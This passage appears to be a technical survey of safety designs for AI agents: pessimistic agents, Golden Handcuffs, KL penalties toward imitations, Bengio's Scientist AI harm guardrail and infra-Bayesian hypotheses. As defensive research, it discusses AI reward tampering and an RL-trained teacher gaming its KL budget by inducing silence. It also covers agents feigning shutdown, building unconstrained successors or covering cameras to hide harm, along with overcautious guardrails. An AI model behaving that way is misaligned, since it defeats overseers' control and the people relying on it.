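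The proof constructs a second world, $\mu_E$, that behaves exactly like the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. To ensure that $\mu_E$ is among the agent's hypotheses, Cohen and Hutter include every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and they consider only events that a program can check quickly enough.

As long as $E$ has not happened, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so the twin's weight stays $c_E$ times the true world's. The hypotheses the agent discards have a total weight of less than $1-\beta$. If the twin's weight is more than $1-\beta$, the agent must keep it, and any plan that immediately causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a plan with a positive worst-case value or, if there isn't one, defer to the mentor.

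Misleading observations could still reduce the true world's weight until its twin drops out. The probability that the weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, however the agent behaves, which gives the bound above.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar twin to keep a robot on its charging dock forever. This agent has a twin for every possible event, but its mentor can still lead the robot off the dock. The result is impressive because, unlike the safety filters and learned guardrails, it needs no labelled examples of harm, and nobody has to foresee specific harms such as a child being shut in a pantry. The result also holds when other hypotheses are adversarial, because they can outweigh the true world and its twin but can't remove them.

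But $\beta$ must be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the twin needs another 20 bits, and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. Then $\beta$ must be within about $8 \times 10^{-39}$ of 1, which takes 38 nines after the decimal point. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world gains weight. If this raised its weight to one half, eight nines would be enough. But ordinary footage still can't rule out the false hypothesis about the valve.

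The protection also weakens as more events come to have precedents. Once the mentor has closed the pantry door on an empty pantry, the simple event "the robot closes the pantry door" has happened, so the toddler's safety then depends on the more complicated event "the robot closes the pantry door with the toddler inside." The twin for that event needs a way to detect her from the history, which could take many more bits unless the true hypothesis already represents her in a form the twin can reuse.

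Cohen and Hutter make an informal case that pessimism would also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the kitchen robot's owners type in its rewards. One hypothesis is that the robot's reward is whatever number gets typed, and another is that it is how satisfied the owners are. An ordinary planner would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. The pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the second hypothesis, under which the takeover would make the owners unhappy and the reward low. Cohen and Hutter say that a reassuring argument like this needs more rigor before anyone relies on it.

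### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves much the same with an agent that averages over its hypotheses instead of planning for the worst of them. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects almost no gain from a new scheme and sees a risk of a very large loss.

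The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected value under its mixture of hypotheses, $\xi$. If that value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. To learn, the agent also defers to the mentor at random times, as discussed below.

A small suspicion is enough to activate the safety rule. Let $q$ be the probability that every reward from now on will be $-L$. Rewards can't exceed 1 otherwise, so

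$$V \le (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,q$$

This is −1 or lower whenever $q$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 10^6$, a probability of two in a million is enough. If the gas leak scored $-L$, an agent like this would reject plan X without help, because even the average would then be about −10,000. It would choose plan Y and call the mentor only if plan Y looked dangerous too.

The agent has never received a reward of $-L$, so it still needs a reason to expect one when something new happens. That reason comes from the universal prior, which contains, for almost any event $E$, a short program that amounts to "the first time $E$ happens, everything turns bad". Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure called stopping complexity to work out how much weight such programs have.

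Imagine a program that reads the robot's history one step at a time and halts at some moment. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly then. The first time the robot turns the valve has a low stopping complexity, because "stop when the valve turns" is a short instruction. An ordinary moment on an ordinary afternoon may have no description much shorter than its number in the sequence. Adding up all the programs that halt at the end of a history $h$ gives its stopping probability:

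$$M_{\text{stop}}(h) = \sum_{p \text{ halts exactly at the end of } h} 2^{-|p|}$$

These probabilities add up to at most 1 over all the moments in one history, so only a limited number of moments can count as very novel.

Now take any program that has predicted the robot's history correctly, and any program that halts at the present moment. A short instruction of $k$ bits can combine them. The combined program outputs the first program's predictions until the second one halts, and a reward of $-L$ at every step after that. It has made no mistakes yet, so the evidence has not counted against it. Adding up all such combinations shows that the agent must give a probability of at least

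$$q \ge 2^{-k} M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

to permanent disaster from now on. If $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is at least $2^{k+1}/(L+1)$, then $q$ is at least $2/(L+1)$, and the mentor takes over.

The same calculation applies to a history that ends with an action the agent is considering. If the agent is in control, its best action has a value above −1, so it can't create a moment this novel.

Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can always decide whether $E$ has just happened. A program that halts the first time it happens needs only a fixed number of extra bits. The final result is therefore that if

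$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has. This condition doesn't contain the weight of the true world, which made the earlier bound so demanding. A larger $L$ also covers repetitions. The agent won't cause the event for the $n$th time as long as $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ is no greater than $L/2^{K(E)+C}$. With an $L$ a thousand times larger than the minimum, the agent would leave about the first 36 occurrences to the mentors.

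### The price of the handcuffs

A higher $L$ protects against more complicated events but makes the agent ask for help more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the safety rule applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w$ is the prior weight of the true world. The bound follows from the fact that the disaster keeps not happening. Each time the agent gives some probability to a negative reward and then receives a normal one, the hypotheses that predicted the disaster lose weight. If we add up, over all time steps, the probabilities it gives to a negative reward $j$ steps ahead, the total is at most $j\ln(1/w)$ on average. A value of −1 or lower requires a discounted probability of at least $1/L$, so

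$$\text{deferrals} \le L(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j\gamma^{j-1}\ln\frac{1}{w} = \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

With $L = 10^6$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, this is about $7 \times 10^8$. At one action per second, a person would have to be in charge for 22 years. The bound is a worst case and the real number could be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

That $L$ doesn't provide much safety either. A million is slightly less than $2^{20}$, so the guarantee covers only events for which $K(E)+C$ is below 20 bits, and $C$ alone might be that large. Each additional bit doubles both the necessary $L$ and the bound on deferrals. A 100-bit event would raise the bound to about $9 \times 10^{32}$ steps, and a program that recognizes a toddler in camera images is likely to be far longer than 100 bits.

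The agent also asks for help in order to learn. At step $t$ it starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the periods slowly get longer. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the paper's bound allows mentors to control up to 35 per cent of the first million steps and 5 per cent of the first billion. These periods let Ebtekar and Cohen say how quickly the agent learns, which Cohen and Hutter could not. The agent does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

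The constants make this result much less useful than it sounds. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall contains a term proportional to $L^2$. With one mentor and the numbers above, the bound guarantees nothing for about the first $10^{43}$ steps, because it is larger than the shortfall of an agent that earned no reward. The theorem shows that safety and learning are compatible in principle, but it can't be used to predict how a real robot would perform.

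### Staying close to an imitation of a person

Developers already use a simpler way to keep an agent near trusted behaviour. The usual method for refining language models and Dreamer 4's last training phase both penalize the agent for departing from a model that imitates people. This KL penalty becomes very large if the agent often does something that model would almost never do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is weaker than it looks. Suppose a person would never turn the valve. A policy that turns it has an infinite divergence from that person's policy. But the imitation is trained only on recordings, so in an unfamiliar situation it may give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives turning the valve a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that turns it every time has a divergence from the imitation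 of only $\ln 1000$, or about 7 nats, which a finite limit on divergence can allow.

Their theorem shows how cheap this can be for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Let $E$ again be an event that has never happened. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave the same way until $E$ happens and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The extra length is about

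$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

where $U$ is the reward function, $d$ is a small constant, and $K(v\xi)$ is the length of a program for a number that sets how much reward the policy must earn. Both hypotheses fit the recordings equally well, so the imitator gives the switch at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its belief. An agent can therefore wait for something simple and new to happen, then pursue reward by any means for a one-off cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

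Short programs in which everything changes when $E$ happens thus make Golden Handcuffs cautious but make the imitator permissive, which lets an agent with a KL budget behave differently once $E$ happens. More recordings barely help, because they only make the simplest new event a little harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

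Other ways to measure the distance can be worse. With a limit on total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, only actions that maximize reward become more likely. This happens even if the agent stays close to the real person instead of an imitation.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and they trained another by reinforcement learning to play a teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

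The teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently easier than keeping the student cheerful. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because once a few lines had been empty, Mixtral predicted more empty lines. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, it could not force the student to stay silent, but it still used most of that budget trying.

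A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly fails to answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The trained teacher's behaviour was therefore probably much further from real people's than from the model's imitation of them. They also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chat model, as a judge. It rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent.

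They also found that, for the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though the budget per token was smaller. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could miss this.

This is good evidence that an agent can amplify simple, unlikely behaviour in an imitation, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are themselves simple. There were also only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

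### An imitation that admits doubt

The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose is to make the imitation pessimistic. Instead of averaging its hypotheses about the mentor, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses allows:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\alpha$ is the set of leading hypotheses, and a smaller $\alpha$ lets in more of them. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about what its owner would do near the boiler. Under the first, the probabilities are 70 per cent for waiting, 30 per cent for leaving and 0 per cent for turning the valve. Under the second, they are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. The lower probability for each action is 50 per cent for waiting, 20 per cent for leaving and 0 per cent for turning the valve. These add up to 70 per cent, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining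 30 per cent probability.

If the true hypothesis about the mentor is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the mentor. The KL penalty for an action the mentor would never take is once again infinite. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

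The agent may find that no policy fits its budget, and then it has to stop or ask. For the imitator alone, the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The imitator can therefore have a greater than 10 per cent chance of asking only a finite number of times. Nobody has tested the proposal, because the ideal imitator is intractable.

### New actions, mentors and successors

All these agents restrict useful new behaviour along with dangerous new behaviour. In a LessWrong discussion of the KL paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replies that past behaviour isn't obviously a worse guide to new situations than past reward. The first commenter thinks it is worse, since people could happily reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some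 of the steps themselves.

Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach may limit an AI to "decently-superhuman performance". Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their agent can't reach an outcome that requires more skill than its mentors have, if that outcome counts as a simple new event.

Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic. They argue that people often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit them. This argument is less convincing at the levels of pessimism that the safety theorem needs, because few patterns in a kitchen are certain to eight decimal places. They also prove that the agent can outdo a mentor in a very simple case, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns 1 and tails 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the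 time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The coin example also reveals a gap in the guarantee. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure the coin is biased. A mentor who made every choice would probably never cause $E$, but with the pessimistic agent in charge, $E$ is certain to happen. The safety theorem still holds for a high enough $\beta$, so the mentor must usually make the final choice that convinces the observer. An agent can thus create a situation in which one more choice will cause an event, and leave that choice to a normally safe mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen ask how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe in situations that other policies have created.

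Some systems rely on a person to watch the agent and block harmful actions, but that person may not notice that a sequence of actions is leading to disaster. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs only a mentor who wouldn't take those actions, even if the mentor couldn't recognize the danger. This is an advantage when people don't understand the agent's plans, although in a kitchen the mentor also has to be available immediately.

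Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that the agent could build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule this out only if $L$ were large enough to cover a description of building a successor, which is probably not short.

An agent that plans as though nobody will ever press its off button won't try to protect itself against the button. But if it learns that people recycle agents whose button doesn't work, it might pretend to shut down. Golden Handcuffs similarly plans as though it will never have to hand control to its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this design to be more robust because the agent's own expected value triggers the handover, but they have not proved this.

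### Versions a computer could run

Golden Handcuffs relies on the universal prior, so no computer can run it exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent can use a restricted set of hypotheses, but is practical only when that set is very simple. Engineers would need an approximation, and the available ones lack some of the theory's attractive properties.

Plaut and colleagues design an agent that asks for help when its current state is too far from every state in which it has seen what the mentor would do, so it doesn't need to calculate a posterior. They assume that similar states call for similar actions, and prove that the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both fall to zero. Unlike the results that start the comparison from the agent's current state, theirs compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so damage the agent has already done, such as ruining a kitchen,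 counts against it.

The difficulty is in measuring how similar two situations are. For states described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, a billion steps reduce the average shortfall to about 3 per cent of its starting level if the latent state has two numbers, but only to about 99 per cent if it has a thousand. A much smaller latent state would help, but the encoder might then leave out the toddler and make two different situations look similar.

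Mentors are also expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act. The agent experiments only when an input is familiar enough to rule out a catastrophic mistake. This works under certain conditions, but the bound again gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows. If every input is far from anything familiar, no method can succeed, because the agent can't safely start learning.

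Another approximation replaces the set of plausible hypotheses with an ensemble of neural networks, which *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, 2025) uses to represent uncertainty about the reward. Its training method, $k$-of-$N$, draws $N$ possible reward functions and optimizes the policy for the $k$ worst of them. Setting $k$ to 1 considers only the worst case in the sample, and setting it to $N$ gives an ordinary average. The resulting policies were cautious in all the test tasks without any task-specific safety information.

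This is probably the most practical of these methods, but a sample can easily miss the hypothesis that matters. In the example of plans X and Y, ten random draws from the posterior have a 90 per cent chance of missing the gas leak, and a hundred draws still have a 37 per cent chance. Networks trained on the same recordings aren't even independent draws. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

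## Scientist AI: bounding the probability of harm from uncertain hypotheses

A pessimistic agent has to be cautious in every choice. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposes instead to let any agent suggest an action and have a separate guardrail reject it if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail gets this probability from Scientist AI, a predictor that weighs many explanations of the data. Bengio calls it non-agentic, meaning that it doesn't choose its answers to bring about any particular outcome. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build trustworthy AI.

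Researchers have long considered using powerful AI only to answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that such an "oracle" has the goal of escaping its developers' control. One of the paper's two designs makes the oracle safe by letting it choose only from answers known or strongly suspected to be harmless. Bengio hopes to train a predictor that never develops such a goal.

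### A noise behind the table

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to carry a pan of boiling water past the table when its microphone picks up a rustling there. The robot has three hypotheses about the cause.

| Cause of the rustling | Posterior | Probability of a burn |
|---|---|---|
| A curtain | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The cat, which might run under the wheels | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| The toddler | 0.05 | 0.4 |

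The average probability of a burn, weighted by the posterior, is about 0.026. A guardrail that used this average and rejected any action above 0.03 would let the robot go ahead, even though the true risk is 0.4 if the toddler is behind the table.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of hypotheses, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Most of the hypotheses may underestimate the probability of harm, but the highest estimate in the set can't be lower than the correct hypothesis's estimate. In the example, the highest estimate is 0.4. If the toddler hypothesis is excluded as too unlikely, the highest estimate drops to 0.02, which is even less cautious than the average. The guarantee therefore depends on which hypotheses are included, and the paper's theorems show how to choose them.

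### When observations are independent

The easier theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that the hypotheses form a countable set of distinct distributions, and that the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ has a prior weight above zero. Under these assumptions, the posterior of $\tau^*$ approaches 1 as data comes in.

Let $x$ be the situation together with the proposed action, $D$ the data, and $h_\tau(x)$ the probability of harm under hypothesis $\tau$. The guardrail uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm:

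$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, h_\tau(x)$$

After some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm is never higher than this hypothesis predicts. Once the true hypothesis has a higher posterior than any other,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x)$$

and dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives the result.

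In the kitchen, the three products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.02. The guardrail therefore uses the toddler hypothesis and rejects the action. This rule lets an unlikely hypothesis determine the decision if it predicts enough harm. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so engineers can't tell when the guarantee starts to apply. A robot's observations also aren't independent, because what it sees next depends on what it has just done.

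### When the agent's actions affect the data

The second theorem drops the assumption of independence. The true hypothesis may now never reach a posterior of 1, but it is unlikely to lose most of its weight. Let $w$ be its current posterior, $p^*(z)$ the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, and $\bar p(z)$ the weighted average of all the hypotheses' probabilities. Bayes' rule changes $w$ to $w\,p^*(z)/\bar p(z)$. The expected value of one divided by the new weight is then

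$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{\bar p(z)}{w\,p^*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w}$$

So the inverse of the weight does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the weight has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter's proof about pessimistic agents relies on the same fact.

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps hypothesis $n$ if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and everything ranked above it:

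$$I^\alpha = \left\{n : P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)\right\}$$

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \max_{n \in I^\alpha} h_{\tau_n}(x)$$

at every time and for every $x$.

In the example, the curtain hypothesis always stays. The cat hypothesis has 0.25 of the top two hypotheses' combined probability of 0.95, so it stays if $\alpha$ is at most about 0.26. The toddler hypothesis stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05.

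| α | Hypotheses kept | Highest probability of a burn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Curtain | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | Curtain, cat | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.4 |

Suppose the three hypotheses began with equal weights and the engineers accept a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so the toddler hypothesis stays and the guardrail rejects the action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees the bound of 0.02 with only 70 per cent probability.

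The most valuable part of the theorem is probably that it holds for every $x$. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, the bound covers all actions at once, so unlike a calibrated margin, it doesn't get weaker when a planner compares many plans. Adding malign hypotheses to the set can't lower the bound, but can raise it and make the guardrail reject harmless actions.

The drawback is that $\alpha$ may have to be extremely small. If the true hypothesis has a prior of $2^{-100}$ and the engineers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. Some very unlikely hypothesis in the set will then predict disaster for almost anything the robot might do. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which behaviour is harmless.

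### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown rewards. There were ten arms, each with ten features that could be on or off. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined which features counted toward the reward, so there were 1,024 hypotheses, and all had equal prior probability. An arm's average reward was the number of its active features that counted, and each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

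If a reward went above a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. Otherwise, the episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four ways of estimating the risk.

| Guardrail | Result |
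|---|---|
| True risk, known by cheating | Almost no explosions with a strict limit on risk |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions with a strict limit, but frequent ones with a looser limit |
| Rule for independent data | Very cautious, like the general rule with a small α |
| General rule, α near 0 | Few explosions, but rejected almost every action and earned little |
| General rule, α near 1 | Rarely rejected anything and exploded often |

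With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the general rule performed much like the simple average. It sometimes earned less and exploded more, and sometimes did the opposite. So the experiment doesn't show that the theorem's rule gives a better trade-off than averaging.

It also shows why a limit on the risk of each action can be misleading. When the guardrail allowed a 10 per cent risk, the bandit exploded often, even with the version that used the true risk. If all 25 actions in an episode carried that risk, the chance of an explosion would be about 93 per cent.

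Each hypothesis had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 0.001. In a separate test with random actions and no explosions, the general rule's estimates for large values of $\alpha$ were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when the true risk was 0.5, large values of $\alpha$ usually produced estimates that were too low. The overestimates came mostly from safer actions, where they matter least.

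### When no hypothesis is true

Both theorems need realizability, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of ten heads makes the first hypothesis about 58 times as likely as the second, and a surplus of ten tails does the reverse. These swings never stop, and they get larger. If only one of the hypotheses predicted harm, a guardrail that discarded unlikely hypotheses might alternate between allowing and rejecting the same action.

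An unsigned draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the guarantee is circular because it assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list. Confirming this would require showing that the system can model everything relevant to harm, and anyone who could show that would already have solved much of the safety problem. The draft also claims that the bound has no approximate version that holds when realizability fails.

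That last claim is a little too strong. With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this divergence is an average over all observations, so the closest hypothesis could predict curtains and cupboards very well and still be badly wrong about a rare burn.

LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defends realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered, by considering a very large set. Hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific theory. This makes it more plausible that the set includes the truth, but it doesn't help anyone find it. A detailed description of a kitchen would also be very long, and the prior gives long hypotheses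 very little weight.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, is the main attempt to manage without a complete true hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives an exact probability to everything. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true as long as the world stays within that set. In the simplest version, the agent solves

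$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{H}(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[U]$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the set of distributions that hypothesis $\mathcal{H}$ allows if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $U$ is the total reward. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members.

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for carrying the pan past the table or 0.8 for taking a longer route, and loses 100 points for a burn. One hypothesis only bounds the probability of a burn, at between 0 and 0.4 near the table and at most 0.001 on the longer route. In the worst case, the expected scores are −39 and 0.7, so the robot takes the longer route. The hypothesis is true whether the noise comes from the curtain, the cat, the toddler or something nobody has thought of, as long as the risks stay within those limits.

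The general definition allows the agent to update on evidence consistently. It replaces the set of distributions with a set $\Psi$ of pairs $(m,b)$. Each $m$ is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, and $b$ is a constant. The value of a reward function $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{(m,b)\in\Psi}\left(\int f\,dm + b\right)$$

After an observation, the scale records how much probability the distribution gave to what happened, and the constant records the reward the agent could have expected if something else had happened. Without them, the agent might abandon a plan halfway through, even though the plan had allowed for everything that happened.

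An agent can still put ordinary weights on several infra-Bayesian hypotheses. This differs from Cohen and Hutter's pessimism, which takes the worst case across exact hypotheses.

In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much reward an agent loses while learning which of these hypotheses is true. Outcomes may follow any distribution the true hypothesis allows, and that distribution may depend on everything the agent has done. They measured the loss against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but are close enough to determine when the loss grows no faster than some fixed power, less than one, of the number of decisions. They applied the theory to a type of bandit and to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but didn't address how to compute the decisions efficiently.

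This is progress on realizability, but it doesn't yet replace the harm bound. Like the error bound for Solomonoff induction, a limit on total loss still allows a single disastrous mistake. A hypothesis broad enough to be true of a real kitchen may also guarantee very little, and guaranteed safe AI has the same problem with broad world models.

### Harm and recorded harm

The bound also requires harm to be a yes-or-no event to which every hypothesis assigns a probability. Bengio and colleagues don't require engineers to write a precise definition of harm, but they leave open how to produce data containing the necessary information. They hope eventually to use ordinary sentences and treat different interpretations of a sentence as further hypotheses.

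This could help with the pantry door. Suppose the rule is "nobody in the house comes to harm", and the system assigns a 5 per cent posterior probability to the interpretation that shutting a crying toddler in the pantry counts as harm. If that interpretation stays in the set, it is enough to block the action, even though no one labelled an example of a shut-in child in advance. The system still has to recognize from its camera and microphone that there is a toddler in the pantry.

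Another problem is that data about harm consists of records. One hypothesis may be about whether harm happened, and another about whether the system recorded any. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay fixed. If the robot covers the camera and hurts someone, the missing record will count as evidence for the second hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both hypotheses in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering counts as harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can reject the first attempt at it. This would stop a SmartVault planner from putting a photograph in front of the lens, if the system could compute the set exactly.

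### Posteriors nobody can calculate

No computer can calculate a posterior over every hypothesis about a kitchen. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate it, but they note that finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than estimating the posterior. If the set omits just the toddler hypothesis, the estimated worst-case probability of harm falls from 0.4 to 0.02.

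The set is always finite, but it can be huge. If the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the set has at most about 230 members. With the $\alpha$ of $8 \times 10^{-33}$ calculated above, the limit is about $3 \times 10^{32}$. Engineers would have to search for the most worrying hypothesis without listing the whole set.

Approximation also brings back the problem with search that the exact theorem avoids. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. LawZero's researchers recommend wider safety margins and withholding an answer when the error might be large. But a planner's search can still find errors larger than the margin, as it can with a safety filter.

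### Learning from claims without imitating them

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how to train the predictor. Most text consists of things people have said, and a model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their goals and mistakes. The training data for Scientist AI therefore separates facts from claims. If a parent says "careful, that's hot", the record might read "At 14:02 the child's mother said that the hob was hot". "The hob was hot" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

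A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain the data. These must include the possibility that each recorded claim is true. A hot hob would explain the mother's warning, the hiss of a water drop and a thermometer reading, so training should favour that single explanation over a separate one for each.

The paper assumes, and argues informally, that such facts will be central to the best explanations and that sentences will keep their intended meanings. It concedes that this only partly solves the SmartVault problem, since some beliefs may not be expressible in words.

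The accuracy argument for Scientist AI is that, with enough data and computing, the predictor will approach the Bayesian posterior and rarely be overconfident. For example, the share of questions on which it reports a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 per cent should fall to zero as training continues. This follows almost immediately from another assumption, that the share of answers that are off by more than any fixed amount tends to zero. The result applies to the questions the system usually receives, so an unusual question can still get a confident wrong answer.

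### Training that ignores consequences

A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose the system tells the parents that the toddler will probably wake up, and they wake her by going upstairs to check. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after deployment, the predictor could learn to make forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. It uses a fixed dataset and must not favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected to cause, in the world. Developers can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence. They can't choose the version of the predictor that worked best in use, which is a common way to improve other products. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

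The paper expresses the idea as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. If $J$ is the training loss and $Q$ the predictor, then

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

so the loss can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand. The training updates have to respect the same symmetry.

One example in the paper shows what this rules out. A number $z$ repeatedly moves up or down by one. The probability of moving up is whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could use this freedom to steer $z$ towards 5. Let $b(z)$ be the announced probability minus one half. Treating mirror-image futures alike requires

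$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

To steer towards 5, the predictor would have to push upwards at both 3 and −3, but the equation makes it push in opposite directions. It could still steer towards 0, because pushing down at 3 and up at −3 is allowed. The symmetry therefore excludes some goals but not all. According to the paper, it is also hard to check from a system's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

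### The odds of a dangerous predictor

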